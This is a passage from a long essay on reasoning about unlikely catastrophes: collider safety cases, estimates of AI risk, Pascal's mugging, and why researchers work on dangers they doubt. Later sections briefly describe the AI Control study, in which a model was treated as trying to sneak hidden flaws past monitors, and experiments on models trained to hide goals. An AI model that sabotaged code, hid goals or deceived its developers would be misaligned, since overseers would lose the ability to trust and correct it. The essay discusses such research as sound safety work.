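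Two teams of physicists wrote safety assessments. They made theoretical arguments and also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature and that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of them. They used evidence of this kind to calculate upper limits on the risk.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected that the limits were too high to reassure anyone. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) gives the example of an upper limit of 2 × 10^-5, or 1 in 50,000, on the chance of destroying the Earth. With 6 billion people alive, a risk at that limit means about 100,000 expected deaths. He recalls that many colleagues resisted even the basic point that a risk should be weighed by its impact as well as its probability. The leader of the team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the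 probability by the world's population.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examines the teams' own figures. The CERN team's main limit put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, which allows 120 expected deaths. The team called this safe and added that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But that is 50 million decades, over which the limit would allow about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven team at first said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error," but withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it.

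Kent asks whether the government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. He thinks it plainly would not, and that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. He also compares the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to the whole human population would require a yearly risk well below 10^-15.

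Some people involved in the decision about the collider thought an artificial risk of extinction was acceptable if it was smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid impact, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by noting that far more people die of natural causes. People may also be able to deflect an asteroid, so they don't simply have to accept the natural risk.

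This does not mean that Kent expected 120 or 100,000 people to die. The Moon's survival rules out a large risk but is consistent with either a small risk or none, and he says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objected that the teams had presented the limits as sufficient without the theory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had already argued that even a one in a million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the result could be a global catastrophe.

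The safety case did contain a flaw. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival doesn't show them whether such disasters are common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument still indicated that the collider was safe, putting the risk below one in a trillion a year. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, reports that the press lost interest after the first reassuring reports and did not return to the subject when errors in them came to light.

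Kent also made a slip in the published version of his 2003 paper, giving the Brookhaven team's most cautious revised limit as 2 in 100,000. The team's figure was 1 in 100,000, which allows 60,000 expected deaths. Kent corrected the error in 2015 after a reader queried it, but the 2026 essay again uses 2 in 100,000. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

Physicists made a stronger case for the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which people feared mainly because it might create a black hole. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones created by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised these layered arguments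 but still wanted more work. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had defended a figure that low.

Both colliders went on to run for years without harming anyone. That is weak evidence about whether the reassurances were good enough, because even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of disaster, they would almost certainly have harmed no one.

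### How people estimate the risk from AI

An estimate of AI risk usually breaks the catastrophe into steps, assigns each step a probability and multiplies. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by asking what could save humanity. They describe four layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
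- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The table gives some examples. Each percentage is the chance that a layer works if the layers before it have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
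|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Two people who disagree moderately about each layer can reach very different final estimates. The strong optimist gives each of the four layers a 10 percent chance of failing, and the pessimist gives each a 90 percent chance. They differ by a factor of nine on each layer, so when the four probabilities are multiplied, their final estimates differ by a factor of 6,561.

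Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction is at least 5 percent. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is a 20 percent chance that both fail. The chance of destruction is then below 5 percent only if alignment and oversight have a combined chance of more than 75 percent of saving humanity when the plateaus fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such confidence is reasonable, especially about oversight, because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and small risks accumulate over time.

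That last argument depends on the time period. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and they count a drastic fall in population or a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction. A forecaster asked about literal extinction by 2100 could share all their views and still give a much lower probability.

Their arithmetic also shows how easily calculation errors arise. They say the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The two chances of survival, 99.99 percent and 34 percent, differ by a factor of about three. They also say someone who gives each layer between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working should put the chance of destruction between 24 and 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent. Neither error undermines the conclusion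 that the risk is significant.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that starting from humanity's destruction and asking what could prevent it leads to better-justified probabilities. Dung, a philosopher in Bochum, replies that people who use this approach tend to overestimate the risk, because they may overlook some of the ways humanity could survive. For example, many powerful AI systems with bad goals might stop one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues classify this as oversight, but someone who thinks only of human supervisors will underestimate the chance of oversight.

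The traditional method is to list what would have to go wrong. A person might think that five things must all happen, with chances of 90, 60, 30, 40 and 20 percent, which gives a risk of about 1.3 percent. This person may have overlooked other routes to disaster, so Dung treats the result as a lower bound. Dung treats the survival estimate as an upper bound and recommends using both. This is useful, but the bounds are only as reliable as the numbers behind them. An optimist who is overconfident about all four layers gets an "upper bound" of 0.01 percent, which may be much too low.

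The possibility of an error in the argument affects the optimist's figure far more than the others. If there is a 5 percent chance that her whole analysis is wrong, and the risk would be 5 percent in that case, her overall credence should be about 0.26 percent, 26 times what she calculated. The same correction would hardly change the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent.

People can also remain uncertain about each input instead of settling on one number. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, allowed for inputs that might be wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent. Someone can think the true risk is probably low and still have a much higher average estimate. For example, a person who is 90 percent sure that the risk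 is 0.1 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent, probably lives in a safe world. But her overall credence in a catastrophe is about 3.1 percent, which is the number she needs to calculate expected value.

### Whether governments should use these estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and they think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

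One way to estimate a catastrophe's probability is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. But no past event resembles the loss of control over a superintelligent machine, and the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are little help in estimating its probability. Another way is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

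That leaves personal judgment. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The forecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them answered close to zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

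A good record on other questions cannot settle who is right, because it is almost no evidence of how well a forecaster handles very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a number below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score higher, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

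Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. These are plausible reasons for distrust, but they don't show how large the bias is. People who build and sell AI systems have a financial reason to give lower estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about public policy, and they don't object to researchers or companies making forecasts for themselves. They argue that a liberal government owes people a justification when it restricts them, such as by stopping a company from publishing its AI model for anyone to use. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

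The usual reply is that a government makes a decision either way. If it lets companies publish their models, it acts as though the risk is too low to justify a restriction, and that judgment has no better statistical basis than the opposite one. A policy that does well if the risk is negligible may do badly if the risk is 10 percent, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give that possibility. Officials who refuse to name a probability still make that decision, but the public can't see how they made it.

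How much the unreliability matters depends on the break-even probability. The $10 million research program that removes 1 part in 100,000 of the risk breaks even at 0.006 percent. Both medians from the tournament are far above this, so a funder doesn't need to know which group is right. But under Jones's assumptions, spending a full year's GDP breaks even at 3.4 percent, and the experts' answers lie on both sides of that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to object to using a disputed number to justify a burden of that size. Their objection is much weaker for modest research, where almost any number in the disputed range leads to the same choice.

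### Pascal's mugging

A different problem, known as Pascal's mugging, arises when a catastrophe is so improbable that only the size of the stakes makes it seem important. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should live as if God exists, because they would lose little if wrong and gain heaven if right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a version of the wager without infinite rewards.

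In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use hidden powers to cause an astronomical amount of suffering if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but you can't give his story a probability of exactly zero, and he can always threaten something worse. If you maximize expected value, it seems that some threat would be large enough to make you hand over the wallet. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the problem to an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system could give in to a threat to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale even if it thought the threat had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real, so it might alter its own goals to become immune to such threats.

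Real decisions can have the same structure. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) discusses Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If that estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, a 10^-30 chance of securing the future is worth 10^20 lives in expectation, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A donor who followed this calculation would give up a nearly certain way of saving thousands of people for a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

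#### Accepting the conclusion

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently great good is better than a modest certainty. One argument for it uses a series of trades. Suppose you are certain to save one life, and someone offers you a 99.9 percent chance of saving ten instead. That looks like an improvement, and so does each further trade that multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 20,000 such trades, you have a chance of about 2 in a billion of saving 10^20,000 lives. If every trade was an improvement, and if A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then you should prefer this final gamble to saving one life for certain.

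Anyone who rejects the conclusion must refuse a trade somewhere along the chain or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every theory must be reckless, be timid, or deny that "better than" carries over. A reckless theory favors giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, while a timid one favors turning down an unlimited increase in the prize to avoid a slight drop in probability. Their result weakens the case against recklessness, but it doesn't establish that recklessness is the least bad of the three.

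#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton defends treating probabilities below some threshold as zero, as many people do in practice. Someone who follows this rule gives the mugger nothing, however much he threatens. She is also timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because one trade in the chain lowers the probability from just above the threshold to just below it, and she must refuse that trade even if it would multiply the lives saved by a trillion.

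Petra Kosonen also objects that a person who ignores small probabilities can be led through a series of trades, each acceptable by that person's own standards, that ends in a certain loss. This is because the person's preferences change as events unfold. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million and holds a ticket for a prize that depends on two independent coincidences, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The combined chance is 1 in 100 million, so she will give the ticket away. If the first coincidence then occurs, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000 and she will pay to get the ticket back, though she could have foreseen this from the start.

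A threshold also needs a rule for grouping outcomes. In a lottery with 100 million tickets, each ticket has a negligible chance, but one of them will win. And there is no agreement on where to set the threshold. At one in a quadrillion, we could dismiss the mugger's claim without affecting any ordinary decision, but at one in a million, many researchers would also have to ignore the possible benefits of their own work.

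#### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney uses stochastic dominance to try to distinguish the mugger's offer from ordinary risks without a fixed threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Nearly everyone agrees that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. On its own, this rule seems too weak to help much. It cannot rank a certain gain of 1 unit against a 50 percent chance of 3 units, because the first is more likely to yield at least 1 and the second is more likely to yield 3.

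Tarsney argues that a person who cares about the total value in the world is also very unsure how much value it already contains. Suppose that, around some target level, each unit of starting value has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A certain gain of 1 unit then raises the chance of reaching the target by 1 in 10,000. The gamble, with its half chance of gaining 3 units, raises it by 1.5 in 10,000, so it is better for this target. If the uncertainty is wide enough, and very high and very low starting values become improbable only gradually, the gamble is better for every target. It then dominates the certain gain, as its higher expected value would suggest.

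Now suppose the mugger offers a one in a trillion chance of a quadrillion units, which has an expected value of 1,000. The offer can raise the chance of reaching any target by at most one in a trillion, because that is its chance of paying out. The certain gain of 1 unit raises the chance of reaching ordinary targets by far more, so the mugger's offer doesn't dominate it. The certain gain doesn't dominate the offer either, because the offer gives a much better chance of reaching astronomically high targets. Under Tarsney's rule, a person may choose either one.

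This matches Tarsney's intuition that taking long shots is rational but not required. A drawback is that the right choice can depend on matters that seem unrelated to it, such as how much happiness there is in distant galaxies. Tarsney admits that this sounds implausible at first. His rule also gives little guidance to a donor choosing between two permitted options.

#### Looking for a better chance

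Yudkowsky considers an AI catastrophe likely, so his case for working on AI does not depend on tiny probabilities. He has explicitly rejected justifying work on existential risk by multiplying a minute probability by a vast payoff. He argues that if a project has only a minute chance of affecting humanity's future, there should be another with a much better chance of an equally large effect, and people should work on that one.

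Kent gives similar advice for speculative hypotheses in physics. Before acting on one, a person should be confident of a lower limit on its probability and should look for other hypotheses that are at least as important, given their probability and impact. This helps with setting research budgets, where a far-fetched threat competes for funding with pandemics, nuclear war and many other far-fetched threats. It doesn't solve the philosophical puzzle, since the tiny chance might be the only one available.

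### The chance that one person's work matters

People who work on AI safety sometimes answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that p(doom) is high. Price, for example, replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the danger itself is too improbable to consider, but it doesn't address the more serious form of the charge.

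Suppose astronomers announce that a large asteroid has a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to push it aside by the power of thought if you give him your wallet. You should keep your wallet, because the chance that paying him would prevent the impact is tiny. The decision depends on that chance, which is p × r in the notation of the break-even formula, and a large p cannot make up for an r of one in a quadrillion.

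A researcher who wants to show that her career is not a response to a mugging therefore has to defend her estimate of r. She can point out that few people work on the problem, that she can test her methods on existing AI systems, and that she could reach the specific companies and officials who might use her results. The stranger with mental powers can't point to anything similar. But she may reach these people without changing what they do, and thousands of others may have equally good access to them.

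Voting is a useful test of whether to ignore tiny probabilities, because many people think it worthwhile even though one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose a voter in a close contest has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better result would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. Her vote would then be worth $30,000 in expectation and take about an hour. If she ignored every chance below one in a million, she would stay at home, and if everyone reasoned the same way, nobody would vote.

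A researcher might think that an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening and that her whole career would remove 1 part in 100,000 of that risk. Like the voter, she would then have a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. If the loss is again $16 quadrillion, her career is worth $1.6 billion in expectation, or $20,000 an hour over 80,000 working hours. That is not far below the value of the voter's hour, so a chance this small is not enough by itself to make the work a Pascal's mugging.

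Statisticians can estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results, but the researcher has no record of averted AI catastrophes from which to estimate r. The voter might also do harm by backing the worse candidate, and the researcher by speeding up a dangerous technology. If her estimate of r is 1,000 times too high, her work is worth about $20 an hour, and she might do more good by taking an ordinary job and giving away part of her pay.

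## Committing to a project without believing its premise

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent may still calculate that her work is worth doing. She then has to spend years designing experiments that matter mainly if the danger is real, while thinking it probably isn't. Scientists have often worked on theories they doubted, and philosophers of science have tried to say when this is reasonable.

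### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means believing it, or at least taking it to be the best one available, and requires evidence. Scientists pursue a theory when they work on it by testing it, refining it or answering objections to it. Laudan wanted to explain how they can reasonably leave a successful theory for a new one that almost always has less evidence. He thought a line of research was worth pursuing if it was solving problems faster than its rivals, a test that *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) explains and criticizes. A brand-new idea has no record of solving problems, so other philosophers have looked for further reasons to pursue one.

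In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) illustrates these reasons with the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess acid, often due to stress, caused them. Much research supported this theory, and treatments based on it worked reasonably well. A famous 1954 study also suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach.

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren set out to show that bacteria cause many ulcers, even though the evidence as a whole still favored acid as the cause. They took the theory seriously because they had seen bacteria in stomach samples, and they knew that a 1954 study that found none had not used the silver stain that might have revealed them. Marshall later drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they cause stomach infections, and the two men won a Nobel Prize.

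Fleisher argues that they were right to start, because some good reasons to work on a theory, which he calls inquisitive reasons, are not evidence that it is true. One is that the theory is testable. Most testable theories are false, but a test produces new evidence whether the theory passes or fails. A theory may also suggest new experiments, as when physicists pictured the atoms of a gas as billiard balls and worked out what else should follow. Even a fact that a theory can't explain may be a reason to work on the theory. Some early astronomers who thought the Sun circled the Earth tried hard to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backward, and their failure was useful evidence against their theory.

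Another such reason is that few other researchers are working on a theory. Fleisher supposes that a rational credence in the bacterial theory in 1980 was about 0.15, while almost none of the field's researchers were working on it. One more person could therefore contribute much more to it than to the acid theory. Such neglect is, if anything, evidence against a theory, because other experts have presumably judged it unpromising. But experts who agree too early that a theory is false discourage the work that might prove them wrong, and Marshall and Warren had trouble getting others to consider the bacterial theory.

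The flat-Earth theory is also testable and neglected, but Fleisher excludes it by requiring a theory to be a live option. A theory is a live option if there is some evidence for it or a good reason to distrust the evidence against it.

The ulcer case is a favorable example because the bacterial theory turned out to be true. If scientists pursued 100 theories with a credence of 0.15 in each, about 85 of them would be false, and few of those projects would become famous. Fleisher's argument must also cover these failures, and he thinks it does, because evidence against a false theory also helps the field. In *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, he adds that researchers who risk their careers on an unlikely theory are courageous rather than reckless if the expected benefit to inquiry is large enough. That benefit is harder to count on in work on catastrophes. Marshall and Warren could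 test their theory directly, but someone who works on a danger that never appears may never learn whether it was real.

### Endorsement

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher uses the term "endorsement" for the attitude of a researcher who is committed to a theory she may not believe. Fleisher imagines an entomologist named Ellie who studies the brightly colored Madagascan sunset moth. Her colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie agrees, but she takes up a newer theory, that the moths use their colors to signal to one another, because few people are working on it. She defends the signaling theory in papers and sometimes says it is right. Outside work, she admits she doesn't believe it.

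A person who endorses a theory in some field of research typically:

- asserts it, or expresses commitment to it in some other way;
- takes herself to be obliged to defend it;
- uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
- plans her research partly around it;
- stays committed to it when contrary evidence appears;
- regards it as a live option, so she does not know it to be false;
- aims to help inquiry succeed.

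People should give up a belief once they think it more likely false than true, but they can endorse a theory they think has only a 20 percent chance of being true. Endorsement applies only within a field of research. Fleisher thinks people should go by their beliefs and credences when they place bets, build bridges or advise on public policy. A researcher may therefore plan her experiments on the premise that AI systems will deceive their developers, but if a government minister asks her how likely that is, she should answer with her credence.

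Fleisher uses expected value to decide which theory a researcher should endorse, but counts only benefits to inquiry. Suppose Ellie gives the warning theory an 80 percent chance of being true and the signaling theory 20 percent. Many people already work on the warning theory, so her help would be worth only 1 unit if that theory is true. Her help with the signaling theory would be worth 10 units if that one is true. If we ignore what she would learn from backing a false theory, the expected values are 0.8 and 2, so she should endorse the signaling theory.

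Fleisher also gives extra weight to a theory that a researcher already endorses, so that she doesn't drop an expensive project at the first setback. Suppose new evidence lowers the signaling theory's probability to 5 percent. Its expected value falls to 0.5, and without the extra weight Ellie should switch. A bonus of 1 unit raises the total to 1.5, so she should stay. Some persistence is useful because contrary evidence is sometimes misleading. But Fleisher doesn't say how large the bonus should be, and a large enough one would keep Ellie working on a hopeless theory indefinitely.

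### How a field should divide its work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks what would be best for a whole field. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives each chemist a better chance, so they all use it, and in Kitcher's example they have still not found the structure.

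Each additional chemist usually helps a method less than the one before. In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where P is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are five chemists, P is 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for models, and each new worker closes half of the remaining gap to P (so k is about 0.69). Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work, so the two chances add up.

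| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | Someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 58.1% | 0% | 58.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 56.3% | 15% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 52.5% | 22.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 45% | 26.3% | 71.3% |
| 0 | 5 | 0% | 29.1% | 29.1% |

The field does best when two of the five chemists work on model building, the less promising method. The fifth X-ray chemist adds only about 2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first model builder adds 15. But a chemist who only wants to be using the method that works will stay with X-rays, because switching would lower her chance from 58 percent to 15 percent.

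Kitcher points out that ambition can help. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all five researchers use X-rays, each has an 11.6 percent chance of the prize, so one of them could raise her chance to 15 percent by switching to models. A second would not switch, because her chance would fall from 14.1 to 11.3 percent. The field then has a 71.3 percent chance of success, which is close to the best it can do.

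Michael Strevens, another philosopher, showed that researchers divide themselves better among projects if their reward depends on how much each of them adds. In the example, the second chemist would then switch to the models too, because she adds 7.5 points there and only 3.75 to the X-rays. Fleisher argues that no reward is necessary, because someone who wants the field to succeed can treat her own marginal contribution as a reason to choose a neglected project. A researcher who estimates her risk reduction share, r, makes the same kind of calculation, since r is lower when many capable people are already doing the work.

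Dividing a field is not always best. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people are working on them. If the whole field is too small to realize even one such method's full potential, everyone should work on the better one. A small field like AI safety could easily waste effort by spreading over too many approaches. The results also depend on the models' assumptions. Slightly weakening two key ones makes the models of Kitcher and Strevens behave quite differently, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of Michael Weisberg's research. Weisberg and Muldoon's own model, in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), still shows a benefit from diversity, and a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research.

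### Whether anyone has to believe something false

Kitcher says that a member of a community may have to "pursue (or even believe)" an inferior theory. He doubts that separating belief from pursuit solves the problem. He argues that a lone truth-seeker should pursue the theory she thinks more likely, because working from a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. She has a reason to pursue the less likely one only as part of a community.

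A forum post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, objects that truth-seekers have more options than this. If the evidence favors one theory by 51 to 49, they can suspend judgment and explore both. Even when the evidence strongly favors one theory, they may choose to work on a neglected one because there is more left to discover.

This objection seems right, at least about belief. The percentages in the table depend on how many chemists use each method, not on what they think of it. Two model builders who expect the X-ray method to win are as likely to find the structure as two enthusiasts, provided they work equally hard and well.

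Researchers might not pursue a project well without believing its premise, and this is the best argument for having some true believers. Fleisher describes a dispute over small skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores, which some scientists took for a new human species and others for modern humans with a disease. The dispute led both sides to look for new evidence and recheck old assumptions. This required people willing to argue for each view, but a person can argue well for a view without being sure of it. A false belief would also affect what a researcher told people outside her field. The division of labor among researchers can therefore justify an unusual choice of project, but it doesn't require anyone to become more confident in the project's premise.

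### Research on a danger that may not be real

Much research on catastrophes is about what would help if a certain danger were real. For example, NASA could test asteroid deflection with DART without anyone believing that a dangerous asteroid was on its way.

An AI researcher can work the same way. She might train a small model to hide a goal and then check whether a particular test reveals it. Her result is equally valid whether AI systems are likely or very unlikely to develop hidden goals on their own. She can learn about r in the break-even formula without settling p, though she still needs a rough idea of p to decide whether the project is worth her time.

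Some conditional work starts from a worst-case assumption. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading AI model, solve programming problems and treated it as though it were trying to slip hidden flaws into the code. They tested whether a weaker model they trusted, together with a small amount of human checking, could keep those flaws out. They assumed bad intent as a test condition, without forecasting that GPT-4 would have it. A safeguard that works against a model that tries to cheat at every opportunity should also work against an equally capable one that rarely tries, so people who disagree about how likely cheating is can agree that the safeguard is useful.

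A failure under worst-case assumptions is harder to interpret than a success, because the safeguard might still be good enough against a less sophisticated and more likely problem. Someone who assumes the worst at every step may reject every practical safeguard. Worst-case results can also mislead when people quote them without the assumption. For example, if a monitor misses 20 percent of the flaws in such a test, readers may wrongly conclude that 20 percent of AI-written code contains sabotage.

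An organization can also divide its work among several assumptions. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic described a portfolio of research covering three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so nobody should build it. Better safety techniques would matter most in the intermediate scenario. Anthropic said its role in the pessimistic scenario would be to collect evidence that the techniques fail and to raise the alarm.

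Anthropic could divide its research among all three scenarios, but it still had to choose whether to train its next model, and it has kept building more powerful ones. In February 2026, as the news site Semafor reported, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company. These decisions fit the intermediate scenario best.

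Companies sometimes act as if a system were dangerous without claiming that it is. OpenAI applies extra safeguards to models that it rates "High" for a dangerous capability. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

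Such a rating makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Suppose they cost $5 million and would remove half of a $1 billion loss if the model is in fact dangerous. The break-even probability is $5 million / (0.5 × $1 billion), or 1 percent. A company that puts the chance at 10 percent should use the safeguards, and it can truthfully add that the model is probably not dangerous. But a reader who sees only the word "High" will take it as a finding that the model is dangerous. A precautionary rating can also become an excuse not to investigate. If a company rates every new model High, nobody can tell from its ratings which models are more dangerous.

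### The charge of dishonesty

Some people accept the expected-value argument for working on an unlikely danger but still find the work somewhat sleazy. A researcher takes a salary for studying the danger and argues that her methods are important, so the people around her naturally assume that she is worried about it.

Philosophers have made a similar complaint about endorsement. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher responds to Elizabeth Jackson, who finds it spineless to assert a theory in a lecture and then admit over drinks to being only 40 percent confident in it. Other critics think the assertion itself is insincere, because people who assert something normally present themselves as believing it.

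Fleisher replies that sincerity means intending not to deceive, which doesn't always require belief. When a scientist reports the result of an experiment, her listeners rely on her word, so she should believe what she reports. When she defends an answer to an open question at a conference, they expect an argument and will probably disagree with her. They know she may only be endorsing the answer, so she doesn't mislead them. As for spinelessness, Fleisher thinks it takes courage to defend a theory for years against the evidence, and humility to admit it is probably false.

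This defense works only if the audience understands the convention. Fleisher concedes that a speaker's words may reach people who don't, and he wants researchers to manage this more carefully. The problem is much worse in AI safety than in moth research, because journalists, officials and donors read the papers. To a newspaper reader, "advanced AI systems will seek power" looks like a forecast, even though a researcher who said it at a seminar may have meant it as an invitation to argue.

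Fleisher discusses an older example that shows a limit of this defense. An atheist scientist can get a grant only if he believes in God, and he is too bad a liar to pretend. Fleisher agrees that believing for the sake of the grant would be irrational, but suggests that the scientist might endorse theism instead. He couldn't get the money honestly that way, because the funder wants believers and would pay him only if it mistook his endorsement for belief. A safety researcher who lets a donor think that she expects a catastrophe is being dishonest in the same way.

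A researcher who doubts her project's premise rarely needs to endorse anything she doubts. She can believe the claim "If a system hid its goals, this test would probably reveal them" and publish it without asserting that any system will hide its goals. If she also tells anyone who asks that she puts the danger at 1 percent and thinks that is enough to justify the work, she has nothing left to conceal. She may still feel sleazy, but at that point the feeling is a poor guide to whether she is deceiving anyone.

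### When a working assumption becomes a belief

A researcher who spends ten years asking what would help if AI systems deceived their developers may forget that the deception is an assumption. Her colleagues share it, her reputation depends on the problem being important, and she can easily think of a dozen ways the deception might happen. All of this can make the danger feel more likely, though none of it is new evidence.

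The geologist T. C. Chamberlin compared a scientist's attachment to her own explanation with a parent's affection for a child in an 1897 passage that Jewett quotes in *What's Wrong With Single Hypotheses*. He thought this attachment begins as soon as the explanation seems satisfactory, and he warned that holding a theory provisionally, for however long, does not justify believing it. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, he proposed developing every reasonable explanation at once so that the investigator has no favorite. A safety researcher could follow this advice by spending some time on the hypothesis that ordinary engineering will keep AI under control, and by working out what she would expect to observe if it were true.

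Fleisher relies more on the research community. He accepts that committed researchers look mainly for evidence that favors their own theories, but thinks this can be useful in a field where advocates of rival theories check one another's work. A field that mostly attracts people who are already worried may have too few rivals to do this. Its researchers have more need of Chamberlin's method or outside critics.

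It also helps if a researcher writes down her credence and her reasons when she begins, so that she can later check what has changed. Suppose her credence rises from 2 percent to 20. She may have learned something that outsiders don't know, but then she should be able to say what it was. If she can't, her commitment to the project probably raised her estimate, rather than any evidence. She can also decide at the start how low her credence would have to fall before she moved to another problem. Fleisher's bonus for persistence may be a good reason to finish an experiment after a disappointing result, but it should never raise her estimate of the danger.

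## Staying motivated when success or need is unlikely

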